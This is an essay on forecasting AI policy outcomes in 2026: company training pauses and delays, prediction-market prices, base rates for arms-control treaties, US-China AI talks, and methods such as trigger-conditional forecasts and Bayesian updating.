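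Yet AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters considered most important. Legislators can usually ignore a majority that votes on other issues, as supporters of the nuclear freeze discovered. The polls were therefore a much stronger reason to expect more politicians to talk about slowing AI than to expect a law by the end of the year. Some politicians did talk about it, including Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for the Senate, who said "we must slow down development of AI".

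Senator Bernie Sanders made the furthest-reaching proposal in Congress, which was to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz describes it as the extreme alternative the companies might hope to avoid by restraining themselves. If so, the endorsements could have made a legal ban less likely, even though they looked like a step towards one. Congress had not passed a ban by early December.

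### What the companies had changed by December

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Customers kept access to its existing models.

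*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) calls this a pause, but Amodei wrote "delayed", and in the same essay he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He considered six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is only about a quarter of the six months that the 2023 letter asked for, and it applied to only one company.

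| Change | Announced | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | 18 August | One company |
| OpenAI adds monitoring that raises computing needs in parts of training by about 20% | 18 August | One company |
| Anthropic pauses some reinforcement learning | About 31 August | One company |
| Anthropic commits to embedded outside evaluators | 12 September | One company |
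| Six companies sign the voluntary White House accord | 29 September | Several companies, but no agreed pace |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | 30 November | One company |

Both partial pauses came before the leaders' joint call, so someone watching only for dramatic statements would have missed them, and dating the start of a slowdown from the September statements would have put it a month late. The table contains no agreed limit on the pace of progress, the part of Amodei's plan that most depended on other companies. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's renewed call for guardrails at the end of November, so the companies were still asking for rules that they hadn't yet agreed among themselves.

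### Polymarket's 40% in October

On 10 October, four weeks after the call, Polymarket posted on X that traders saw a "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) said people had considered such a pause "fringe just months ago".

With three weeks left, 40% implies a chance of about 16% a week. Kalshi's 13% in June, spread over the rest of the year, implied about 0.5% a week for any of four companies. Traders in October were therefore betting on a weekly rate more than thirty times as high, for one company, under a possibly different definition of a pause.

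Some increase made sense because Anthropic had paused some training at the end of August, but its proper size depends on the period used to estimate how often pauses happen. One pause in the ten weeks since 1 August suggests about a 26% chance of another in three weeks, while one since the beginning of 2023 suggests 1.5%. The price was above both estimates. The shorter period inflates the rate because it starts just before a burst of trouble, and the longer one includes years when the models were far less dangerous.

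Whether 40% was reasonable depends on the contract's rules, which the announcement didn't include. If any partial halt counted, as on Kalshi, 40% was high but defensible. It was very hard to justify if Anthropic had to stop all training, since Amodei had just written that he didn't mean halting. Anthropic does not appear to have announced any pause that October. If the contract resolved "no", the 40% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.16, but one result can't prove that traders overreacted.

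Traders may also have been right to expect a delay but wrong about the month. The delay that Amodei revealed on 30 November applied to a run due to start in November, so it could easily fall outside a contract that expired on 31 October. A price that reaches the news may also be the peak of a brief jump, because prediction markets advertise their most striking prices.

### When leaders change their words

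A forecaster in July 2026 might have given a 3% chance that the leaders of four rival companies would endorse a slower pace by the end of September, and a 3% chance that their companies would agree to a month-long halt before 2027. The leaders did endorse a slower pace, so the first forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.94, which is very bad. A halt still looked unlikely, so the second forecast would probably score 0.0009. The first error would not show that the second forecast was too low, because leaders can endorse a slower pace without their companies agreeing to halt.

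She should still have revised the second forecast after 12 September, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that leaders who were going to agree on a halt had a 90% chance of making such statements first, and leaders who weren't had a 20% chance. The statements then multiply the odds of a halt by 4.5, which raises 3% to about 12%, where a forecaster who read only the headlines would have stopped. But both Amodei and Altman added that they didn't mean stopping. If leaders heading for a halt would say that 30% of the time, and other leaders 90% of the time, the clarification divides the odds by three and brings the forecast back to about 4%.

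The same reasoning supports a larger revision to forecasts of modest steps. Statements like these are easy to make, but a company that has made them loses credibility if it then does nothing, especially after a public dare like Sacks's. That was a good reason to expect Anthropic or OpenAI to do something visible within a few months, such as announcing a delay or transferring staff.

Governments can also do more to slow AI than their public statements suggest. Trump called the danger a hoax, and fifteen days later he signed an accord with the companies on safety controls. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that his administration had also privately asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) sometimes slowed the release of new models. It is unclear whether every company complied,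 according to VandeHei, and the agency disputes the account (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If VandeHei is right, officials sought a limited halt to one line of research while the president was publicly rejecting a slowdown, and a forecasting question about it could have resolved "no" because nobody outside knew.

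## Forecasting an international AI treaty

Amodei argued that American AI companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If so, a longer slowdown would need an agreement between governments. The United States and China discussed AI risks in 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on the AI it may build. Agreements that limit what countries may build have usually taken more than four years from first proposal to signature. Governments have agreed on warnings and hotlines much faster, sometimes within months of a crisis.

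### Four possible outcomes

A forecast of an "AI treaty" could refer to any of four outcomes:

1. Governments issue a joint statement, which creates no legal duty.
2. They sign an agreement that commits them to do something.
3. The agreement enters into force, usually after enough countries have ratified it.
4. Inspectors or other evidence confirm that the parties are complying.

A treaty effort can stop at any of these stages. At a two-day summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, but no treaty followed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but still isn't in force, because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and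 then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

Each stage therefore needs its own forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States and China have a 90% chance of issuing another joint statement on AI by the end of 2030. If they do, they have a 15% chance of also signing binding limits by then. Signed limits have a 70% chance of taking effect in time, and limits in effect have a 60% chance of verified compliance by the same date. Multiplying these chances in sequence gives forecasts of 90% for a joint statement, 14% for signed limits, 9% for limits in effect and 6% for verified compliance.

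For the United States to join a treaty, the Senate must also approve it by a two-thirds vote, and in 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but a later president can often withdraw from it easily. Forecasters should give a much lower probability to a question that resolves "yes" only with Senate approval than to one that counts any signed text.

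### How long treaties have taken

The table lists four well-known successes and three efforts that stalled. The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, and the Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and the Mine Ban Treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

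| Effort | First serious proposal | Signature | Entry into force | Years from proposal to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9.3 |
| Montreal Protocol | April 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 4.4 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.1 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1992 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 5.2 |
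| Ban on making nuclear material for weapons | September 1993 | None | None | 33.2 so far |
| Inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention | September 1994 | None | None | 6.8 (talks collapsed in July 2001) |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | April 2013 | None | None | 13.7 so far |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. The first row begins with a call by India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, for a halt to all nuclear testing. If it began in August 1962, when the United States and Britain proposed a draft of the partial ban, the interval would be one year instead of nine.

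The four successful efforts took a total of 25 years to produce four signatures, a rate of 16% a year. Including the three stalled efforts brings the total to 79 years and lowers the rate to about 5% a year. Over the four years to the end of 2030, the higher rate gives a 50% chance of a signature and the lower rate gives 19%.

Even 5% a year is probably too high, because the table leaves out most failed proposals. If ten more efforts had each gone ten years without a signature, the rate would be 2.2% a year, or 9% over four years. The Mine Ban Treaty is also a poor guide to AI, because its supporters went ahead without the United States, Russia and China, and a limit on advanced AI would achieve little without the United States and China. Leaving that treaty out of the original seven lowers the rate from 5% to about 4% a year, or 15% by the end of 2030.

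These rates are for signature only. If ratification takes a year, a treaty has to be signed by the end of 2029 to be in force by the end of 2030, and the 15% falls to 12%. The chance that a signed treaty never takes effect lowers it further.

None of the seven efforts produced a signature in its first four years, so a forecast for AI depends on when the effort is taken to have begun. One possible start is May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Counting from then, an AI treaty would be ready for signature in the autumn of 2027 if it took as long as the Montreal Protocol, and in 2032 if it took as long as the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

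### Crises and drafts

Only the test ban clearly followed a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and both leaders then looked for ways to reduce the danger. They already had the Anglo-American draft from two months before the crisis. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in eleven days.

The Montreal Protocol is a partial case of sudden political change. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, which made the problem seem urgent. But governments had signed a framework convention on ozone two months earlier, and Nordic countries had been proposing limits since 1983. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, endorsed international limits in 1986.

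The INF Treaty owed more to a change of leader than to any crisis. President Reagan proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and Soviet negotiators walked out two years later. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and eventually accepted terms close to Reagan's. The Mine Ban Treaty followed neither a sudden crisis nor a change of leader. Campaigners had publicised the harm from mines for years. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference by inviting everyone back to sign a ban within 14 months. Austria already had a draft to work from.

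All four treaties thus had a draft or an outline of terms about a year or more before signature. An existing draft is therefore a useful sign that a treaty may follow, but it is far from sufficient. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft of about 200 pages on biological weapons inspections.

Agreements that require less of countries can come much faster. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report such accidents, and it was in force by the end of October. The negotiators built on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree on a hotline and had it working two months later. Neither agreement limited how many reactors or weapons a country could have.

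Advocates of AI limits have also drafted terms in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, sets out the worldwide halt described in the previous section and the stages leading up to it. They concede that the agreement "is not going to be implemented tomorrow". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how such limits would end. It proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the main risks and what would be enough to let development continue. Governments might sign a temporary limit more readily if they had already agreed on the conditions for ending it, though arguing over those conditions could also delay the limit.

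### What governments have agreed on AI

An international AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, began studying the idea in 2019 and opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It exempts national defence, gives governments wide discretion in how they apply it to private companies, and sets no limit on how capable AI systems may be. It needed five ratifications to take effect and was not yet in force at the end of 2025.

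Anyone who predicted in 2023 that the United States would sign a binding AI treaty within two years was therefore right. Few people who want a treaty to control advanced AI would count this one, so a forecasting question needs to specify which obligations a treaty must include to count.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's reports are not supposed to prescribe policy, and the dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026, but the Assembly approved them by a large majority.

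Talks between the United States and China advanced in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

The two sides agreed on more in September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the governments established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel but that the summit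 brought no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extended a narrower statement about nuclear weapons that President Biden and Xi had made in November 2024. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

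These results are at the first of the four outcomes or slightly beyond it. If both countries staff and use the incident channel, they will have done something practical, even without a treaty. But a channel can go unused. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary.

### What forecasters and experts expected

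Most published expectations of an AI treaty are in words rather than numbers. One of the few numerical forecasts is the 5% mentioned earlier for an international pause on training at the start of 2028. Judging by the record of past treaties alone, some kind of signed agreement would be more likely than that, but a training pause is a much narrower outcome.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, collected 362 responses from foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026 for its questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*. CFR asked how likely it was that a binding treaty on the most advanced AI, with verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting, would be in force by 2035. This question about the third outcome is well defined, but respondents chose one of five answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of giving a probability, so nobody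 can calculate a Brier score for their forecasts in 2035.

The same experts rated how coherent the world's AI rules would be in 2035, on a scale from 0 to 100. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that the median was 29 and more than 80% of ratings were below 50. These ratings measure expected coherence, not the probability of a treaty. An expert could expect a strict treaty between two countries and still rate the world's rules as fragmented because all the other countries set their own rules.

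In a CFR survey of 350 experts, more respondents chose a US-China agreement than any other route to a binding multilateral one. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call such an agreement "a dim prospect". They also write that over 70% of respondents consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. Their fuller results support a weaker claim, that over 70% think an accident would make AI rules more coherent. An expert can believe that and still think an accident is unlikely, or that it would improve the rules only slightly.

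The survey closed before the summer's safety failures and the Washington summit, so respondents might be more hopeful now. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was already more positive in May, when it described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as "promising". Someone who gives a binding agreement a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050 could call its prospects "dim" or "promising", so the two descriptions needn't conflict.

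Company leaders were doubtful too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Eight months later, they publicly backed a slower pace. No binding agreement has followed in the eleven months since the forum, but the doubts were mostly about a longer period, so it is too early to say who was right.

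### Why an agreement could come quickly

Two leaders can reach an agreement faster than 190 governments can. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and in six months their governments went from an announcement by only one of them to a dialogue and an incident channel. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the May summit as a chance to restart official talks, and both countries took that chance. If a serious accident happened, officials who already knew each other could build on work in progress, as the negotiators did after Chernobyl.

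*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that a Chinese safety framework and a draft American bill use similar computing thresholds to identify advanced AI. It suggests that an agreement could cover systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, if they also had abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. A shared definition would make an agreement easier to negotiate.

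The main reply is that the fast progress has all been on measures that require little sacrifice. An incident channel, for example, doesn't require either country to give up a model, a chip or a weapon. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). That same week, his administration tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Six months of quick agreement on communication are therefore weak evidence about how long it would take to agree on a limit on AI development.

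The computing threshold would also need regular revision. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could get the results of a 10²⁶-operation run with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the limit. A treaty that took six years to negotiate could be out of date when signed unless it included a quick way to change the threshold.

### Why distrust and verification might prevent one

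Each government would have to believe that the other was not cheating. Satellites can find a large data centre, but from outside, one used to train a new model looks much like one used to serve customers. Inspectors could learn more by examining the chips and software, but they might also learn commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues, who want an agreement, list leaks of sensitive information among its risks. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

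That lead makes the terms hard to settle. Brookings quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would probably put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on the United States. China has reason to reject a deal that binds it more tightly. The United States faced the same problem in 1946, when it offered to hand over its atomic weapons to international control once an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed.

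A more immediate reason to doubt that a treaty will be agreed is that Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using for cyberattacks. An official with this view will be slow to give up that lead in exchange for promises in a treaty.

Negotiators have sometimes avoided the verification problem by leaving out whatever they couldn't check. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to look for underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. They later agreed to ban only the tests that each could detect from a distance. An AI agreement could similarly begin with the largest data centres, which are few and use enormous amounts of electricity, and leave smaller ones for later. It would miss any dangerous work that needs little computing, just as the 1963 ban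 left out underground testing, which continued for decades.

Governments can also change their minds about inspection. Soviet leaders had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, yet under the INF Treaty they let Americans live beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and monitor what came out. A forecaster in 1982 who assumed Soviet secrecy was permanent would have put the chance of that treaty much too low. But even if governments agreed to inspections for AI, they would be less reliable, because a copied model fits on a few hard drives, while missiles are large objects that inspectors can count and watch people destroy.

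Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could easily issue another statement on AI, since they made announcements about it after each of their last two meetings. They are much less likely to agree to binding limits. If the treaty record implies about a 4% chance of such limits each year and the leaders meet four times a year, each meeting has roughly a 1% chance of producing them. A draft text or an agreed inspection method published beforehand would be a good reason to raise that estimate, but neither government has published one.

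## How far to adjust a forecast for possible shocks

The evidence doesn't justify raising all forecasts of rapid AI regulation, moratoria and treaties, although the argument about AI policy ends by recommending this. A better method is to estimate the chance of a trigger event and the chance that governments would act after one, then compare the result with the published forecast. Some forecasts will turn out to be too low, while others will already be high enough.

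### The cost of raising every forecast

Suppose 100 bills each have a 2% chance of becoming law, and a forecaster forecasts 2% for each. Her expected Brier score is 0.0196. If she adds ten percentage points to every forecast to allow for shocks, her expected score rises to 0.0296, about 50% worse.

Adding an amount *d* to every forecast changes the average Brier score by

*d*² + 2*d* × bias

where a status quo bias counts as negative. Adding ten points therefore helps only if forecasters have a status quo bias of more than five points. The best increase is equal to the size of the bias, and the gain is the square of the bias. Correcting a six-point bias perfectly would improve the score by only 0.0036.

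Few of the groups in the earlier sections had a bias that large. The Good Judgment Project's untrained forecasters overestimated the probability of change by about 19 points, so adding ten more would have worsened their score by about 0.048. The same increase would have worsened its superforecasters' score by about 0.012. The forecasts of border changes over 25 years were three points too low, but adding ten points would still have made them slightly less accurate. The forecasts for five AI policy events were seven points too low, so the increase would have helped, but they were too high if the executive order of June 2026 counts as a "no".

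Multiplying the odds has a smaller effect on low forecasts. Doubling them turns 2% into 3.9% and 50% into 67%. But the forecaster still needs evidence that forecasts of this kind are too low. She would also apply the same correction to a bill that almost nobody supports and to one that might pass after the next accident.

### Splitting a forecast by trigger event

A forecaster can treat those two bills differently by considering separately what would happen with and without a trigger:

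P(action) = P(trigger) × P(action given trigger) + P(no trigger) × P(action given no trigger)

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use the same formula to connect a forecast with an intermediate question that might change it.

Take an invented case. Each year there is a 30% chance of a trigger, such as a serious AI accident. Congress has a 15% chance of passing binding limits on AI developers in a year with a trigger, and a 1% chance in any other year. The yearly chance of action is then

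0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.052

or 5.2%, and 87% of it comes from years with a trigger. If the rate stays constant, it compounds to about 23% over five years.

Splitting a forecast doesn't automatically raise it. But if the crowd on a forecasting platform says 2%, and she keeps the same chances of a trigger and of action without one, the crowd's forecast implies that Congress would act after only 4.3% of triggers. If she has good evidence that the share is closer to 15%, she should go above the crowd. Others can then dispute the 15% instead of arguing about status quo bias in general.

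The table shows what happens when she halves or doubles one input and leaves the others alone.

| Input changed | Chance in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 23% |
| Trigger: 15% | 3.1% | 15% |
| Trigger: 60% | 9.4% | 39% |
| Action after a trigger: 7.5% | 3.0% | 14% |
| Action after a trigger: 30% | 9.7% | 40% |
| Action without a trigger: 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% |
| Action without a trigger: 2% | 5.9% | 26% |

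The chance of action after a trigger affects the forecast most, slightly more than the chance of the trigger itself. The chance of action is also hard to estimate, because there have been few serious AI accidents. If anything from 5% to 40% seems plausible, the yearly forecast could be from 2.2% to 12.7%. Counting how often accidents in other industries have led to new laws would narrow that range.

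The chance of action without a trigger has little effect in the table only because it is so small. A one-point change in this input moves the forecast more than a one-point change in any other, because it applies in 70% of years. Rounding it up from 1% to 5% would raise the yearly forecast from 5.2% to 8%.

A forecaster can easily count the same laws twice. If she took her 1% from the record of all years, that record probably includes some laws that followed accidents, so adding a separate term for triggers inflates the total. She also needs to define the trigger in writing beforehand. A forecast that a law will survive needs the same treatment, perhaps with a change of government as the trigger.

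The AI safety failures of summer 2026 would count as a trigger under many definitions. By early December, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI in response. Suppose a forecaster had thought the chance of a law after a trigger was equally likely to be 5% or 25%, for an average of 15%. One trigger without a law should lower that average only to about 14%. If her question had counted voluntary agreements as action, the White House accord in September would have been a reason to raise her estimate.

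### When the yearly rate is uncertain

The 23% figure for five years assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly hazard rate. If she instead thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, her forecast for the first year is the average, 5.5%.

If nothing happens that year, both rates remain possible, but the lower one fits the calm better. A calm year had a 99% chance under the lower rate and a 90% chance under the higher one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the higher rate is correct falls to

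(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 47.6%

and her forecast for the second year is 0.476 × 10% + 0.524 × 1%, or 5.3%. More calm years lower it further:

| Calm years so far | Probability that the rate is 10% | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 48% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 38% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |

A long period without shocks is evidence against the idea that regulation is overdue, unless there is separate evidence that shocks are becoming more likely, such as more frequent accidents.

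A single event changes her forecast much more than a calm year does. If a law passes in the first year, her probability that the rate is 10% rises from 50% to 91%, and her forecast of another law the next year rises from 5.5% to 9.2%. This assumes that the first law doesn't satisfy the demand for a second.

Uncertainty about the annual rate also lowers long-range forecasts. A known rate of 5.5% gives a 76% chance of at least one event in 25 years. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the chance is only 58%, because 25 years without an event is still likely at the lower rate. Over five years the difference is small, 25% against 23%.

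### After a trigger occurs

In the invented case, a trigger nearly triples the forecast for that year, from 5.2% to 15%, but inaction is still much more likely than action. A forecaster who wrote down the 15% beforehand will find it easier to resist dramatic news coverage. She should also lower the forecast as the policy window closes. If two-thirds of the 15% falls in the first six months and they pass without action, the chance for the remaining six months is 5.6%.

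After a trigger, news comes quickly, and people tend to misjudge how much each item should change their minds. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) argue that people usually know which direction a piece of news should move their beliefs but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat most news as moderately strong, overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones.

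In an experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks and gave the probability that it came from each. The green deck had more spades and the purple deck had more diamonds. When the decks were almost identical, so the card revealed very little, people reacted as if it were about twice as informative as it was, but they reacted too little when the decks were very different.

A signal's strength here is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal is if one answer is true than if the other is. If the true strength is *S*, the strength that people perceived was on average about

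0.88 × *S*^0.76

The two are equal at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Applying this formula to politics is speculative, but it suggests how large the errors might be. Suppose a forecaster gives a law a 5% chance of passing, and then ten independent pieces of minor news arrive, each 1.1 times as likely to appear if the law will pass as if it won't. She should raise her forecast to 12%, but if she followed the formula she would raise it to 19%. If she instead received one piece of news with a likelihood ratio of 10, such as party leaders agreeing to hold a vote, she should raise her forecast to 34% but would raise it only to 22%.

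The pattern also appeared outside the card experiment. Basketball fans overreacted to a basket early in a game and underreacted to a late one, which was stronger evidence of who would win. Prices in sports betting and stock options moved too much when the outcome was far off and generally too little near the end. For a policy question with a distant deadline, forecasters are therefore more likely to overreact than underreact to speeches and rumours.

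Augenblick and colleagues don't expect the pattern to hold everywhere. People may ignore very weak news, and they tend to underreact when they can't tell whether news makes an outcome more or less likely. News about AI policy is often ambiguous in this way. For example, when company leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, their call could have either raised or lowered the chance of a legal ban.

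Tournament forecasters appear to overreact on balance. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events. They added up the squared changes in each forecast, including the final move to 0 or 1. If people update correctly, this total should on average equal *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first forecast. The forecasters' total was 20% too high.

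A forecaster can run the same test on her own record. If she goes from 10% to 30% and back twice, then to zero when the question closes, her squared changes add up to 0.17, compared with an expected 0.09. One such question may be bad luck, but if her totals are consistently too high across many questions, she should make smaller changes.

The right adjustment may also depend on the type of question. In the experiments in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2021), people underreacted to information when judging the underlying state of affairs but overreacted to the same information when forecasting future outcomes. If politics works the same way, forecasters might be slow to conclude that Congress has become more willing to regulate AI, yet too quick to raise the chance of a particular bill. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren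 and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction when a situation is complex and the signals are noisy, which describes the weeks after a political shock fairly well.

### Evidence on the proposed remedies

Researchers have tested several ways to improve forecasts, though mostly not on rare political shocks. Some of the best evidence is for probability training and teamwork. In the Good Judgment Project, training mainly reduced noise, while working in teams also reduced bias. Satopää and colleagues estimate that lower bias alone cut individuals' Brier scores by 0.8% with training, and by another 6% when trained people worked in teams. The project told team members to question each other's reasoning and avoid groupthink.

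Because that bias was towards change, joining a team would probably have lowered the probability a typical forecaster gave to a new law. Open debate might also help people who expect too little change, but these results don't show that it does.

Conditional questions, such as "if a serious AI accident occurs, will Congress pass a law within a year?", supply the inputs for the trigger calculation. A forecaster has to choose which triggers to ask about, and a dramatic one isn't always the most useful. Researchers measure a question's value by how much its answer is expected to reduce uncertainty:

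value of information = *H*(*p*) − *q* × *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀)

Here *q* is the chance that the trigger happens, *p* is the current forecast, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the forecasts with and without the trigger. *H*(*x*) measures uncertainty in bits and equals −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. In the invented case, learning whether the trigger will happen reduces uncertainty by 0.055 bits on average. For a catastrophe that would raise the forecast to 50% but has only a 1% chance of happening, the average reduction is 0.012 bits, because the catastrophe almost certainly won't happen.

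In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. But only eight forecasters rated the questions, and the study measured how much they expected to change their minds, not whether their forecasts became more accurate. The method also took a great deal of work.

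Dai and colleagues used market prices to test whether AI systems can find such questions. They gave eight models 293 Polymarket questions, asked each model to name an intermediate event to watch, and measured how far the market moved when that event was settled. The best model's questions scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. The models are several months out of date, so newer ones may do better.

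When the researchers gave other AI forecasters the answers to the best model's questions, the forecasters' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. This shows that the questions were worth watching, but real forecasters wouldn't have the answers in advance, so they shouldn't expect the same gain from only asking the questions.

The wording of a question mattered a lot. One Polymarket question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The market price moved when police made arrests but barely changed when charges followed four days later. Dai and colleagues scored the question about identification or arrest at 0.135 bits and the one that also required charges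 at 0.002. Someone watching for an AI law should likewise choose the earliest event that would really change the odds, such as a deal between party leaders, instead of a later formality.

Another remedy is the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and list the reasons. A forecaster who gave a strict AI law a 2% chance could imagine that it is 2028 and Congress has passed one, and then explain how it happened. *The premortem* describes an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams that used the technique found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and were better at spotting potentially catastrophic events that are hard to predict.

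*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports less encouraging results from four studies with 2,345 people, on subjects such as basketball predictions and health goals. Imagining failure made participants less confident, especially compared with imagining success. But they also blamed the imagined failure more on causes outside their control, such as luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. Veinott (2020) notes that few controlled, randomised experiments have tested such methods.

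A premortem is a reasonable way to list possible triggers, but it doesn't show how likely they are. It could make forecasts worse, since people may give a tiny risk too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. The forecaster should estimate each trigger's probability separately, using past cases where she can.

A Bayesian network extends the trigger calculation to many events. It is a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. A forecaster needs two conditional probabilities for a law that depends on one trigger, but 32 for a law that depends on five, because each added trigger doubles the number. For rare political events, most of these would be guesses.

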